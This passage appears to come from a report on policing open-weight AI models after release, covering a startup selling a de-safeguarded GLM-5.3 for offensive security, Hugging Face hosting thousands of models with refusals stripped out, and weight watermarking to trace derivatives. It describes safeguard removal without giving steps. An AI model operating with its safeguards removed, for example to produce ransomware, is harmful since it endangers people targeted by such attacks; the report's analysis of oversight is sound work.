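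The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. In August 2026 the administration introduced voluntary safety checks for new models before release. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, these checks do not apply to open-source models, and no federal policy obliges developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

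Gizmodo's *While AI industry frets over safeguards one company is building a model* describes one result from that same summer. A startup in Palo Alto sells a version of GLM-5.3 for offensive security work and testing, without many of the model's usual safeguards. The company kept some limits, and 商傳媒 reports that the model will not produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Of the rules described here, only the European code mentions fine-tuning attacks, and none sets a minimum level of resistance for release.

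### What anyone can do after release

Once the weights are public, the websites that distribute them hold most of the remaining controls. The largest is Hugging Face, which lets anyone upload models. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

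These models do not clearly break the policy, because removing refusals from a model is not the same as designing it for attacks. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It left up the same uploader's other unrestricted models, including another version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. It also left up models that other people had openly described as being for offensive use, including one supposedly tested on producing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

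People who work with these models disagree about how much the platform should remove. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for stripping out refusals, describes the result as simply an "answering machine" and says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but he distinguishes a determined criminal who removes safeguards alone from a website that offers the finished product to everyone. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals can be removed, would like a compromise that lets people customise models without removing every safeguard.

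Woodward's distinction seems the right one for judging what platforms can achieve. Removing an altered model from a popular site won't stop anyone who can alter the original, but it does affect people who can't, and they probably outnumber the experts. The effect is shrinking, though, because removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far easier, according to WYSU (2026).

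A platform that wanted to enforce a stricter policy would first have to find the models, and uploaders can change a model's name or label in seconds. Casper and colleagues describe two kinds of technique that could help. Developers can build a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model, into the weights. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to determine whether one descends from the other. Either technique could identify an upload as derived from GLM-5.3, for instance, but the platform would still have to test whether the upload refuses harmful requests, and do so for thousands of models. Neither technique affects copies that people have already downloaded.
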